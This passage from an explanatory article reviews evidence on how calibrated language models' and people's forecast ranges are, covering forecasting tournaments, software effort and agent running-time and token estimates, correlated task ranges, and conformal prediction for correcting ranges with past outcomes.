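| GLM-5.3 | 0.152 | 0.141–0.164 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.155 | 0.142–0.169 |

The top four are too close to rank. FutureSearch's own system, which combines several forecasts, scored 0.123. The company doesn't report coverage for the numeric questions, so these results can't show whether the newer models' 90% ranges are better calibrated than those from the spring.

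FutureSearch did more than most to check for leaked answers. Opus 5's training data runs to May 2026, close to the date of the questions, so the company asked the model about five events from that month, such as who won the Kentucky Derby, and it got none right. Its advantage over other models was also no larger on questions that resolved soon after its training ended, though it should have been if the model had seen the outcomes. Knowing more about the news from that spring may still have helped it search.

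### Live tournaments against people

A live tournament avoids the problem of settled answers more reliably, because participants forecast before anyone knows the outcome. Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs tournaments in which developers enter bots built on language models. It also pays a team of ten Pro Forecasters, people with excellent forecasting records, to answer some of the same questions. On numeric questions, Metaculus asks for a full probability distribution rather than a single range.

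It compares the two teams with a head-to-head score, which is positive when the bots do better. For an event that happens, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the bots' probability divided by the Pros' probability. If the bots said 60% and the Pros 50%, the score is 18. On a numeric question, the score depends on how much probability each team put close to the true value.

The table compares the ten best bots with the Pros in two seasons.

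| Questions | April–June 2025 | January–April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Numeric | −23.2 | +3.5 |
| Yes or no | −14.8 | −2.5 |
| Multiple choice | −32.9 | −5.0 |
| All | −20.0 | −1.3 |

Each numeric figure is based on only 21 questions, and Metaculus gives no margin of error for these figures. If numeric scores varied as much as scores overall, the margin would be about 19 points either way in 2025 and 8 points in 2026. So the Pros were probably better at numeric questions in 2025, the bots have probably improved since, and the 3.5-point lead could easily be luck.

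Better models may not be the only reason for the improvement. Every numeric question on the site has a lower and an upper limit that forecasts should generally stay within. Metaculus notes that the prompt for its own bots left these limits out in the 2025 season. Three of those bots were on the ten-bot team that season, and none were on the 2026 team.

The limits also make the task easier than the manager's. They give a forecaster a rough idea of the answer's size, which models seemed to lack in QuantSightBench. And the site rejects forecasts that put almost no probability within the limits, so an answer in the wrong unit often doesn't count against a bot.

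The team result also overstates how well any single model forecasts. Metaculus averages the ten bots' distributions, which gives a wider distribution when they disagree. Over all question types in early 2026, the best bot alone scored −4.5 against the Pros, while teams of two to ten scored around −2. Nine of the ten Pros individually beat every bot. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that only four Pros beat every bot the next season, when the bot team finished 0.26 points behind the Pros, practically a tie.

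In the early 2026 tournament, Metaculus ran eight models in both a standard and a high-reasoning version, and the high-reasoning version scored better every time. GPT-5.1, for example, averaged 11.3 with high reasoning and 4.6 in the standard version. These scores cover all question types, but they suggest that extra reasoning can make a model's forecasts more accurate even when it doesn't improve the coverage of the model's ranges, as in QuantSightBench.

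The better-known claim that AI has caught up with the best forecasters is about probabilities of events, not ranges. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* made the claim in July 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes it, reporting that language models haven't matched the firm's human forecasters in its client work, although the sample is small. Good Judgment sells those forecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer. Even if the institute is right, a model could be excellent at judging how likely a project is to finish by June and still give ranges that are too narrow.

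### Comparison with statistical models

For quantities with a long history, such as weekly sales, a statistical model may give better ranges than a language model. *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on 190 real series of search trends, commodity prices and exchange rates. TimesFM-2.5, a model trained on number series, received only the past values. Gemini 2.0 Flash also received text about relevant events and holidays, but still did slightly worse.

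Gemini had won easily on an older benchmark with invented context. Liu and colleagues explain that the invented texts were so specific that following them nearly gave away the answer. Real news seldom specifies exactly how much a number will change.

They also used 120 of the search-trend series to test how much a language model's apparent skill depends on having seen the answers. The table shows the average error, relative to that of a simple reference forecast, before and after June 2024, when the two models' training data ended. Lower is better.

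| Model | Type | Before June 2024 | After June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Language model | 0.514 | 0.594 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Language model | 0.606 | 0.681 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | Number series | 0.563 | 0.573 |
| Moirai-2.0 | Number series | 0.691 | 0.696 |

Gemini outperformed TimesFM in the period covered by Gemini's training data but did worse than TimesFM afterwards. The errors of the two time-series models hardly changed, so the later period wasn't much harder to predict. A firm that tests a language model on its own old sales figures may also overestimate how well the model will forecast future sales. The risk is smaller if the figures were never public, but the training data may still cover the recessions and shortages that affected them.

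Both language models are old, and the test measured the error of single estimates rather than the quality of ranges. However, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, an August 2026 survey by Xu, Tang and colleagues, similarly finds no good evidence that language models continue a series of numbers more accurately than specialised models do. In one experiment it describes, removing the language model from several forecasting systems left their accuracy unchanged or improved it.

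Xu and colleagues see more promise in language models when the important information isn't in the numbers yet, such as a new regulation or a supplier's announcement. Liu and colleagues also found that simple combinations of forecasts that used the text could beat strong individual methods. If the manager had years of weekly data on records moved, they could sensibly take the range from a statistical model and use a language model to look for reasons the coming weeks might differ. With only three or four past migrations, there is no series to extend, so the range has to depend more on the language model.

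## Estimating costs and durations

Costs and durations can't fall below zero but can run far over, so their ranges usually need more room above the best estimate than below it. *A Review of Surveys on Software Effort Estimation* (Moløkken and Jørgensen) summarises surveys in which 60% to 80% of software projects overran their planned effort or schedule, and average overruns were 30% to 40%.

People can also understand the job differently, or the job can change along the way. Jørgensen and Moløkken's *Eliminating Over-Confidence in Software Development Effort Estimates* describes a twelve-page specification for a web system that drew bids based on 30 to 800 hours of work. When 19 teams from a single company estimated the same system, their estimates ranged from 88 to 5,200 hours, largely because they had different systems in mind. A range for the migration should therefore either allow for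 changes in scope or explicitly exclude them.

Estimates can affect outcomes too. A team whose 30-day estimate becomes its deadline may drop features to meet it, or spend any spare days on extras. Either way the job takes about 30 days, which makes the estimate look better than it was. And a customer who picks the lowest of several bids will often pick an underestimate.

### How well people do

Jørgensen and colleagues had trouble finding data to test people's ranges. About 30% of the more than 100 industrial software projects they examined had a minimum and maximum effort for each activity, but only three projects had records of actual effort that allowed a comparison. Most estimators therefore never find out how often the actual effort falls outside their ranges.

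The table shows results from those three projects and several other groups. The last row comes from an experiment by Jørgensen and Teigen in which developers learned the true effort after each task.

| Who gave the ranges | Requested certainty | Share containing the actual effort |
|---|---|---|
| Student teams, 195 activities | 90% | 62% |
| Three industrial projects, 49 activities | "Very unlikely" to miss | 21%, 33% and 44% |
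| 20 professionals, one project | 90% | 10% |
| The same 20 in five teams | 90% | 40% |
| 12 professionals, 30 tasks with feedback | 90% | 64% on the first ten tasks, 81% on the last ten |

The 10% is weaker evidence than it looks because all 20 professionals estimated the same project. It took about 2,400 hours, more than any of their best estimates. If bad luck made the project take that long, they all missed for the same reason, although its leader reported no exceptional problems.

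Technical knowledge didn't help in that experiment. None of the ten developers and project managers gave a range that contained the true value, but two of the five managers who handled contracts did. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that the developers listed the pieces of work and left some out, while the others compared the whole project with earlier ones. The evidence is weak because there were only five people in each role.

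Professionals also pay little attention to the confidence level. Jørgensen, in *The Ignorance of Confidence Levels in Minimum-Maximum Software Development Effort Intervals*, hired 62 developers to estimate a small project and asked half of them for 80% ranges and half for 98% ranges. The median width was 40% of the best estimate in the first group and 44% in the second. Judging by records of past work, the 98% ranges should have been about 2.5 times as wide as the 80% ranges.

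Thinking about past overruns isn't enough to widen people's ranges. In Jørgensen and Moløkken's experiment, 19 teams gave a range they were "almost sure" of, and nine of them first wrote down how far similar projects had missed their estimates. On average, those nine recalled that 34% of those projects had overrun by at least half. Yet their maximum averaged 146% of their best estimate, about the same as the other teams' 150%. Their minimum averaged 88%, compared with 71% for the other teams, so remembering past errors made their ranges narrower.

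### How long a model's own work takes

The manager might give the migration to an AI agent, a language model that carries out tasks with software tools, and ask how long it will take. In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi (2026) asked four models this question before each of 68 tasks, such as writing code or summarising text. The tasks took between 1 and 90 seconds. GPT-5's median estimate was 6.1 times the actual time, and GPT-4o's was 3.6 times. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and OLMo3-7B, gave median estimates of 0.78 and 0.55 times the actual time, but their estimates did not correlate significantly with the actual times.

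These models had no clock, and the same 200 tokens of code might take 4 seconds on one computer and 20 on another. Garikaparthi tested whether they could still predict which of two tasks would take longer. They ranked nearly all random pairs correctly. He then chose 26 hard pairs, and their accuracy fell to between 46% and 58%, about the same as guessing.

In 11 of the hard pairs, the task labelled harder was the faster one, and GPT-5 ranked only two of these correctly. A model that guessed would do that badly 3% of the time, but four models were tested, and the chance that at least one of four guessing models would do that badly is 12%. The times within each pair were also very close, such as 9.4 and 10.1 seconds in one pair. So the test suggests that GPT-5 judges duration by apparent difficulty, but it may still be able to tell a short job from a long one.

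*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested newer agents on 222 longer tasks, including programming, web research and office work. Each agent forecast its running time in minutes, then did the task in a separate session with no time limit. The last column shows the typical factor by which forecasts were too high or too low.

| Agent | Median forecast | Median running time | Forecasts that were too high | Typical miss |
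|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 min | 6 min | 83% | 3.8× |
| GPT-6 Astra | 15 min | 10 min | 66% | 2.9× |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 15 min | 13 min | 63% | 2.6× |

Although the medians were identical, all three agents gave longer forecasts for longer tasks, roughly in proportion to the actual times. Much of Sol's error was a consistent overestimate by a factor of about three, which a manager could correct by dividing Sol's forecasts by three.

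Both studies asked the models for single numbers, so they can't show whether the models' ranges would be calibrated. But we can use the forecast errors to estimate how wide a range should be. Fable's forecasts were about 1.3 times too high on average. If the logarithms of its errors follow a bell curve, a 90% range has to run from about one-seventh of the corrected forecast to seven times the corrected forecast. A corrected forecast of 10 minutes would need a range of about 1.5 to 70 minutes.

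A clock helps agents judge how long a task took. On 23 finished tasks, agents with a tool that reported elapsed time estimated the duration almost exactly. They also did well without the tool if the record of their work contained timestamps. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko removed the time cues, Sol's typical error rose from a factor of 1.07 to 5.4, and the other two agents' typical errors reached a factor of about 2.6. But a clock can't show in advance how many steps a task will need, and the agents' forecasts of task duration were poor even though they could check the time.

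An agent's running time also depends on how long it is told to work. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked for 16 times as much time on the same task, Astra worked 12 times as long, Sol 5 times and Fable 1.9 times. Astra's score improved on only 23% of the tasks, and in 14 of the 158 runs whose records could be classified, it seemed to finish and then waited for the time to pass. An agent that sees a forecast of its running time can therefore treat it as an instruction and work for about that long, so a fair test has to keep the forecast out of the agent's prompt.

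### How long a person would need

The prompt should specify who will do the work, because a model may estimate human time when asked about itself, or its own time when asked about a human. If staff will do a migration, for example, the estimate should be of their time, not the agent's running time. In an early AgentTime experiment, Fable 5's estimates for a skilled professional were about four times as long as its estimates for itself.

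Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, estimate human time without asking a model for it. They look at which AI models succeed at a task and infer its difficulty from that. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty *b*, the probability of success *P* satisfies

ln[*P*/(1 − *P*)] = *a*(θ − *b*),

where *a* measures how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. Liu and colleagues fitted this formula to results from many models, then compared the difficulties with human times for 170 tasks. The logarithm of human time rose roughly in a straight line with difficulty, and each extra unit of *b* multiplied the time by 2.26. A task two units harder than a one-hour task should therefore take a person about five hours.

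The method's estimates were between half and twice the true time for 92% of a set of computer-security puzzles with known human solving times. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, which estimated the times from task descriptions, ranked the puzzles roughly correctly but consistently overestimated the times. On a set of software problems, their estimates were too similar to separate the longer jobs well.

This comparison also used single estimates. The 92% suggests a rough range of half to double the estimate, but only for puzzles like these. Liu and colleagues left out any puzzle that no model could solve. The method also needs many models to attempt the task, so it can help check a model's time estimates on test problems but can't be used to estimate how long the manager's migration will take.

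### Software effort and project cost

Many studies of software effort predict story points, which teams use to rate the relative size of tasks. Bui, Dam and Hoda (2025), in *An LLM-based multi-agent framework for agile effort estimation*, trained a small Llama model on past ratings and found that it beat earlier methods in most comparisons. *Story Point Estimation Using Large Language Models* (2026) uses data from 16 projects and concludes that language models are a promising option for teams with few past ratings.

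Accurate predictions of story points are not evidence that a model can predict a project's duration, because story points are themselves estimates. If a team always underestimates testing work, a model that predicts the team's story points perfectly will underestimate it too. Teams also use different scales, so five points may mean two days in one team and two weeks in another.

In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Predicting Cost and Duration*, Carpenter, Wu and Eisty (2024) trained GPT-3.5 on recorded effort to estimate a project's cost in hours from up to ten facts known early on, such as the team's size and experience. Their database held 7,518 projects, but only 35 had all ten facts.

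All three studies collected single-value estimates, so none shows whether a language model's 90% ranges for software project costs contain the true cost 90% of the time.

### The cost of running an agent

There is better evidence on ranges for the tokens an agent uses, which often determine its price. Token use is skewed because an agent usually rereads the whole record of its work each time it calls the model. If the first call reads *L* tokens and each call adds *g* tokens to the record, *n* calls read a total of

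*nL* + *g* × *n*(*n* − 1)/2.

If the first call has *L* = 10,000 input tokens and each later call has *g* = 2,000 more than the one before, the input totals 580,000 tokens for 20 calls and 1.96 million for 40, so doubling the number of calls more than triples the input.

*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied eight models on 500 real software problems. For the same model and problem, the most expensive of four runs typically used about twice as many tokens as the cheapest, and up to 30 times as many in extreme cases. The models' own forecasts of their token use were single estimates rather than ranges. They were usually too low, and their correlation with actual use was at most 0.39.

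Agents in AgentTime overestimated the minutes they needed, while these models underestimated the tokens they used. This may be because models base time estimates on how long people take, but their token estimates don't account for how often they will reread the same text. The two studies used different models and tasks, though, so this is a guess.

*TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested 90% ranges for the total tokens used on a task. The ranges agents gave before starting a task contained the true total 52.7% of the time. Ranges from a statistical model trained on earlier runs, then widened using its errors on other tasks, contained it 82.0% of the time. The model's interval scores were also 32% better on average across forecasts made before and during the work.

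Before the work started, the statistical model's single-number estimates were on average 2% less accurate than those of the best of four alternatives, but once it could update them after each completed call, they were 28% more accurate. A manager can likewise ask for a new range after each stage of the migration.

In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) also asked for updated ranges. They showed five models the record of a partly finished task and asked how much more of a resource it would use. The tasks included puzzles, software problems and a simulated warehouse that used money, time and storage space. The ranges contained the true value 0% to 50% of the time, depending on the model and task. On every type of task, every model underestimated the remaining amount more often than it overestimated it.

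These hit rates are harder to interpret than those in TokenCast because the scoring doesn't use a nominal level. A range scores zero if it misses the true amount or is at least as wide as that amount. If a task needs another 10,000 tokens, a range of 5,000 to 15,000 scores zero even though it contains the answer. This rewards narrow ranges even when wide ones would better reflect the model's uncertainty.

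A simple projection often predicted spending in the warehouse about as well as the models did. It assumes that spending will continue at the average rate so far, so if the first 4 of 12 rounds cost $40,000, the other 8 should cost $80,000. Any range for a job already under way should at least predict better than this projection.

The manager pays for more than tokens. *ACEM* (El-Ramly, 2026) proposes a formula that adds the cost of supporting software and of people who check the agent's work. The formula is untested, and El-Ramly has not yet set its constants, but it points to a problem with giving each cost a separate range. An agent that makes more mistakes uses more tokens on new attempts and needs more correction from people, so both costs tend to be high together.

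### Combining task ranges into a project range

Suppose the migration has ten tasks, done one after another. Each task's duration follows a bell curve with a mean of 10 days and a 90% range of 5 to 15 days. The expected total is 100 days, but its range depends on whether the tasks tend to run late together.

Jørgensen and colleagues found that project teams typically combine the minimum and maximum values of their activities more or less mechanically. Adding the bounds here gives 50 to 150 days. That is far too wide for a 90% range unless every task runs early or late to the same degree, because otherwise tasks that finish early offset some of the delays.

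If σ is the standard deviation of one task and ρ is the correlation between any two, the variance of the total is

10σ² + 90ρσ².

The first term comes from the ten tasks and the second from the 90 ordered pairs of different tasks. Since the half-width of a bell curve's 90% range is proportional to its standard deviation, the half-width for the total is

5 × √(10 + 90ρ).

| Assumption | Half-width | 90% range for the project |
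|---|---|---|
| Bounds added together (ρ = 1) | 50 days | 50 to 150 days |
| Independent tasks (ρ = 0) | 16 days | 84 to 116 days |
| Correlation of 0.3 | 30 days | 70 to 130 days |

If the correlation is really 0.3, the range calculated by assuming independence contains the true total only 61% of the time. The range calculated by adding the bounds contains it more than 99% of the time.

Even without a disaster that hits every task, a correlation of 0.3 arises if something common to the whole project, such as the team's speed, typically makes all the tasks about 17% longer or shorter than expected, and the rest of the variation is independent. A shared error of that size seems quite possible, given average overruns of 30% to 40% in the surveys. A shared error is also likely when one person or one model estimates all ten tasks.

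Small changes to a single task's range matter much less than the correlation between tasks. Moving from independence to a correlation of 0.3 nearly doubles the project's half-width, to 30.4 days. Widening one task's range from plus or minus 5 days to plus or minus 6 then raises it only to 31.0 days. The manager should therefore spend more time looking for causes that could delay many tasks at once than debating whether one task might take 15 days or 16.

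Breaking the work into smaller pieces makes the assumption of independence even more dangerous, because splitting tasks only averages out the errors they don't share. For 100 one-day tasks, each with a range of plus or minus half a day, assuming independence gives a project range of plus or minus 5 days. If the tasks' errors have a correlation of 0.3, the range is plus or minus 28 days.

Making every range too narrow causes just as much trouble. If the tasks' 90% ranges contained the true duration only 62% of the time, as the students' ranges did, each would have to widen from plus or minus 5 days to plus or minus 9.4. With a correlation of 0.3, the project range would grow to plus or minus 57 days. The manager can estimate this kind of error from finished projects.

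Skew changes the centre of the project range as well as its shape. Suppose each task still has a median of 10 days, but its 90% range is 5 to 20 days and its duration is lognormal. The average duration is 10.9 days, because long delays raise the average more than early finishes lower it. The expected total for the ten tasks is 109 days, but adding their medians gives 100.

With a correlation of 0.3, the 90% range for the total is now roughly 70 to 160 days. The lower bound is about the same as with the bell curves, but the upper bound is 30 days higher. The project has a better than even chance of taking more than 100 days, even though each task is equally likely to take more or less than 10 days.

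A simple simulation can handle both correlation and skew. For each run, the manager draws one factor that speeds up or slows down every task and a separate factor for each task, then adds up the resulting durations. The 5% and 95% quantiles of several thousand totals give the project range. A language model can write the code, but the size of the common factor should come from past projects if there are any.

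When tasks run at the same time, the project's cost is the sum of their costs, but its duration is that of the slowest task. If ten independent tasks each have a 5% chance of taking more than 15 days, the chance that at least one does is 40%. That chance is lower if the durations are positively correlated, because long delays then tend to fall in the same projects.

These calculations leave out any work that nobody listed. If the manager forgets that staff need training on the new database, even perfect ranges for the other ten tasks will give too low a total. Asking for a separate range for the whole migration, based on how long similar ones took, can reveal the omission.

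## Correcting ranges with past outcomes

Models' 90% ranges have mostly been too narrow. A manager who has a model's ranges for finished projects can correct this without knowing the cause. The manager finds how much wider those ranges needed to be to contain 90% of the outcomes, then widens the next range by that amount. Conformal prediction is a version of this method that comes with a proof. The past cases with known outcomes are called the calibration set.

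### The method step by step

Suppose there are *n* finished projects, and project *i* has the range *l*ᵢ to *u*ᵢ and the actual duration *y*ᵢ. The manager gives each project a score:

*s*ᵢ = max(*l*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ − *u*ᵢ).

The score is the distance from the outcome to the nearer bound of the range, positive if the outcome fell outside the range and negative if it fell inside.

The manager then sorts the scores and takes the *k*-th smallest, where

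*k* = ⌈(1 − α)(*n* + 1)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. Call that score *q*. The corrected range for a new project runs from *l* − *q* to *u* + *q*. If the old ranges were too wide, *q* is negative and the new range gets narrower.

The same steps work better on the logarithms of durations, because a score then measures a ratio instead of a number of days. Here are three of the manager's 19 past projects.

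| Model's range | Actual duration | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 40 to 60 days | 50 days | ln(50/60) = −0.18 |
| 8 to 12 days | 6 days | ln(8/6) = 0.29 |
| 10 to 14 days | 21 days | ln(21/14) = 0.41 |

With 19 projects and a 90% level, *k* is 0.9 × 20 = 18. Suppose the 18th smallest score is the 0.41 in the last row, which is ln 1.5. The manager divides the new range's lower bound by 1.5 and multiplies its upper bound by 1.5, so 20 to 30 days becomes about 13 to 45 days. The corrected range contains the 40 days the migration took, and its interval score is about 32, compared with 210 for the original range.

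*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) credits the coverage guarantee to Vovk, Gammerman and Saunders. *Conformalized Quantile Regression* (Romano, Patterson and Candès, 2019) introduced the version that moves the two bounds of an existing range. Both papers mostly use "split" conformal prediction, which keeps the calibration cases separate from the data used to build the model.

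### Why the guarantee holds

The proof assumes only exchangeability, which means that shuffling the 19 old projects and the new one would not change their joint probability. This holds for independent draws from the same distribution, but not if the projects get steadily harder.

The new project also has a score, though nobody knows it until the work ends. The corrected range contains the true duration exactly when

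ln *l* − *q* ≤ ln *y* ≤ ln *u* + *q*.

Rearranged, this means that ln *l* − ln *y* and ln *y* − ln *u* are both at most *q*, which is the same as the new score being at most *q*.

If all 20 scores are ranked from smallest to largest and there are no ties, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places, because the scores are exchangeable. It is at most *q*, the 18th smallest of the other 19, exactly when it takes one of the first 18 places, which has probability 18/20, or 90%.

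In general the probability is *k*/(*n* + 1). Because *k* is (1 − α)(*n* + 1) rounded up, the probability is at least 1 − α and exceeds 1 − α by less than 1/(*n* + 1). Ties can only raise coverage.

The same argument gave a 90% range for the model's next reply from 19 earlier replies. But the scores here use real outcomes, so they include any error that all the replies share.

The proof doesn't require a good model. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that the guarantee holds even when the scores are random noise, though the ranges are then useless. A model that can't predict anything about migrations will still get the right coverage, but its ranges will be too wide to plan with.

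### Why a fixed number of days works badly

If the manager had used days instead of logarithms, and several of the 19 projects had taken about a year, the 18th smallest score might have been 40 days. The range of 20 to 30 days would then become −20 to 70 days, and a range of 300 to 400 days would become 260 to 440, which might still be too narrow. Overall coverage would be 90%, but most of the misses would be on the long projects.

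The logarithmic version widens every range by the same factor. Epstein and colleagues in effect did this on FermiEval, where the bounds are powers of ten, and it brought coverage of the 99% ranges close to 99%.

Another option is to widen each range in proportion to its own width. *TEMPER* (2026), a paper on a system for forecasting series of numbers, reports that the system's uncorrected 90% ranges contained 13 of 24 outcomes. Ranges built by putting a margin based on past errors around each median forecast contained 20. Widening the original ranges in proportion to their width raised the number to 23, and these ranges were about a fifth narrower than the ones built from margins. Doubling every range did best, with 22 outcomes and the lowest interval score. But 24 cases are too few to settle which method is better, and nobody would have known beforehand that doubling would work well.

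The proportional correction works well only if the model gives wider ranges when its estimates are worse. If its widths are arbitrary, a very narrow range stays too narrow after tripling.

Romano and colleagues compared methods on artificial data whose spread varied from case to case. A standard method that put the same margin around every estimate gave 90% ranges with an average width of 2.91. Their own method started from estimated quantiles, so its ranges were already wider where the data were noisier. Those ranges had an average width of 1.99, and both methods covered about 91% of outcomes.

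A single correction also moves both bounds by the same amount. If nearly all the manager's misses were late projects, moving the lower bound down would widen the range with little benefit. Romano and colleagues therefore offer a version that scores each bound separately and allows a 5% chance of a miss on each side. Its guarantee is stronger, but with 19 projects the correction for each bound depends on the worst case on that side.

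### How many past cases it takes

The *k*-th smallest score exists only if *k* is no larger than *n*, so a 90% range requires at least 9 past cases, a 95% range 19 and a 99% range 99. With fewer cases, only an infinite range keeps the guarantee. A manager with four past migrations can use the largest of the four scores, but that gives an 80% range. This is because the new score has a one in five chance of being the largest of the five.

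With these minimums, the guarantee holds on average over many possible calibration sets. The manager has only one, which might contain unusually smooth projects. Angelopoulos and Bates explain that if the cases are independent, true coverage varies across calibration sets according to a beta distribution with parameters *n* + 1 − *m* and *m*, where *m* is (*n* + 1)α rounded down. For 19 projects and 90% ranges, the parameters are 18 and 2. The table shows where true coverage falls for the middle 90% of calibration sets.

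| Past cases | True coverage of "90%" ranges |
|---|---|
| 9 | 72% to 99% |
| 19 | 77% to 98% |
| 99 | 85% to 94% |
| 1,000 | 88% to 92% |

With 19 projects, there is an 8% chance that true coverage is below 80%. That is still much better than many of the uncorrected ranges. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest about 1,000 cases for most purposes, which is realistic for a company that predicts delivery times but not for one that migrates databases.

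Hobor and colleagues applied a proportional correction to the eleven models whose 95% ranges had contained the truth only 9% to 44% of the time. Coverage rose to near 95% for most combinations of model, reasoning setting and dataset. They corrected each combination separately, using 30% of its answers for calibration, so no calibration set had more than 30 cases. With so few cases, the worst error in the set determines the width of every corrected 95% range. Hobor and colleagues recommend at least 15 cases, but 15 are too few to guarantee 95% coverage, because even a correction based on the largest of 15 errors guarantees only 15/16, or about 94%.

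They also say that the ranges had to become 2 to 5 times as wide, but by their formula the increase was larger. The corrected range extends *q* times the old full width on each side of the estimate, so a *q* of 2 to 5 makes it 4 to 10 times as wide as before. For example, if a model estimates that 20% of a group smoke, with a range of 18% to 22%, the corrected range might be 4% to 36%, or wider.

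### Collecting usable past ranges

A manager who never saved any ranges can still get them by asking the model about finished projects. The prompt should describe each project as it looked before work began. A description taken from the final report might mention a supplier's bankruptcy, which would make the model's estimates for finished projects more accurate than its estimates for new ones can be. The outcome must also be absent from the prompt and from the model's training data.

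The manager should use the same model, wording and settings for the calibration projects as for the new project, and should not use the calibration projects to choose the prompt. If they try ten prompts and keep the one that did best on these 19 projects, that prompt's scores on them will look too good, and the correction will be too small.

Leaving out unfinished projects also makes the correction too small. If the manager uses every project that started this year and has already ended, the list will be missing the ones that are running very late. It is safer to use all the projects that started before a date early enough that all of them have ended.

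### Ranges for a model judge's scores

Much of the research on conformal ranges from language models concerns models used as judges. Developers often have one model rate another's writing from 1 to 5, because human raters are slow and expensive. In *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge*, Sheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) built ranges meant to contain the human rating 90% of the time.

They recorded the probabilities the judge gave to the tokens 1 to 5, and used cases with human ratings to turn these into a range. They compared nine conformal methods with three judges. For each dataset, they made 30 random splits, using one half for calibration and the other for testing. The table shows average coverage and width for seven of the methods, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. The widest possible range is 4 points.

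| Method | Consistency of summaries: coverage | Width | Maths reasoning: coverage | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CQR (Romano and colleagues' method) | 94.2% | 1.15 | 95.7% | 3.53 |
| CQR, each bound separately | 95.0% | 1.25 | 98.8% | 3.89 |
| Boosted CQR | 87.8% | 1.01 | 82.5% | 3.08 |
| LVD | 92.4% | 1.01 | 89.6% | 3.08 |
| Boosted LCP | 89.2% | 0.76 | 85.9% | 3.36 |
| CHR | 89.0% | 0.67 | 78.7% | 1.98 |
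| R2CCP | 90.9% | 0.69 | 85.1% | 2.15 |

R2CCP, which estimates a whole distribution of possible ratings, did best on the summaries. Its ranges were 40% narrower than those of CQR and still contained the human rating 91% of the time. On the reasoning task, the methods' ranges either missed too often or covered most of the scale.

A small calibration set makes coverage vary without lowering its average, so it can't by itself explain the low coverage on the reasoning tasks. Sheng and colleagues suggest that it does, since each task had only about 200 cases, which leaves about 100 for calibration. But over 30 random splits, average coverage should still have been within a point or two of 90%, or above it, so the coverage guarantee must have failed. One possible cause is that some methods used the same cases to fit their prediction formula and to measure its errors, which makes the errors look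 too small. This problem would shrink with more data, and Sheng and colleagues did find that coverage rose towards 90% with more calibration cases.

Rounding the bounds to ratings that people can give also raised coverage. If ratings must be whole numbers, a range of 2.2 to 3.9 contains only the rating 3, and extending it slightly to 2 to 4 adds two more. Moving a bound inward to the nearest possible rating doesn't lower coverage. The manager, working in whole days, can likewise report 13.3 to 45 days as 14 to 45.

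The middle of the corrected range was often a better estimate than the judge's own score. GPT-4o mini's ratings of summary fluency had a mean squared error of 3.9 against human ratings. Using the midpoints of the R2CCP ranges reduced this to 0.44, because the calibration cases had revealed the judge's consistent bias. Showing the range to the judge and asking it to rate again was less reliable. Some judges kept a score outside the range because the instructions allowed only whole numbers.

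Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026), in *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score*, repeated the experiment on 5,717 cases with models that judge answers about images. R2CCP's ranges came close to 90% coverage for all three judges, but LLaVA-Critic's ranges were 3.05 points wide on average, out of a possible 4. After rounding, more than two-thirds of LLaVA-Critic's ranges covered over three-quarters of the scale.

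The same judge and method gave ranges only 0.68 points wide on a set of image captions, also with 90% coverage. Captions are an easier and more uniform task. Each caption's rating was also an average from several people, while each answer in the other set had only one rater. If two people would rate an answer 2 and 4, no method can predict one person's rating precisely.

Overconfidence in a judge's probabilities had surprisingly little effect on its corrected ranges. Gemini 2.5 Flash put more than 99% of its probability on one rating in 83% of cases, far more often than the other two judges, yet its corrected ranges were the narrowest, at 2.85 points. Kumar and colleagues explain that the small probabilities left for the other ratings still carried information about likely errors.

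### Using past cases as examples in the prompt

Splitting the data wastes cases when there are few of them. The original form of conformal prediction, called full conformal prediction, avoids this by testing every possible answer. To test 25 days, the manager pretends that the migration took 25 days, adds it to the 19 finished projects and fits a prediction formula to all 20. If the migration's error is among the 18 smallest, 25 days stays in the range. The manager then repeats this for 26 days, 27 days and so on. The same ranking argument proves the guarantee, but the manager has to refit the formula for every candidate.

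*From predictions to confidence intervals* (Huang, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) avoids the refitting by using a transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models. A transformer can learn a pattern from examples in its input without further training. It takes the known cases and a candidate answer as input and predicts every case in one pass.

On artificial data with a linear pattern, the transformer's coverage approached 90% as the number of examples grew, much like that of an ordinary regression refitted each time. Split conformal prediction gave less stable coverage when there were few examples. With 50 examples, the transformer took 0.31 seconds and the two regression methods about 0.4 seconds. The time saved was small, but it could be larger for models that are slow to fit.

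The results don't yet carry over to chat models. Huang and colleagues used small transformers with a simplified design that treats all the examples alike. Ordinary language models read text in order, so shuffling the examples can change their predictions, and the proof doesn't apply to them.

A manager can still put some past projects in the prompt to improve the estimates, but should calibrate the ranges on different projects. If the prompt includes the fact that a project took 21 days, the model can easily give a range that contains 21.

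### Coverage for each kind of case

The guarantee applies to average coverage over all cases, so coverage could still be lower for complex migrations than for simple ones. Ideally, coverage would be 90% for every kind of project, but Angelopoulos and Bates note that no method can guarantee this in general.

A partial solution is to divide the cases into a few groups and calibrate each one separately, which statisticians call Mondrian conformal prediction. The guarantee then holds within each group, but each group needs at least 9 cases for 90% ranges. The manager with 19 projects has barely enough to calibrate simple and complex migrations separately.

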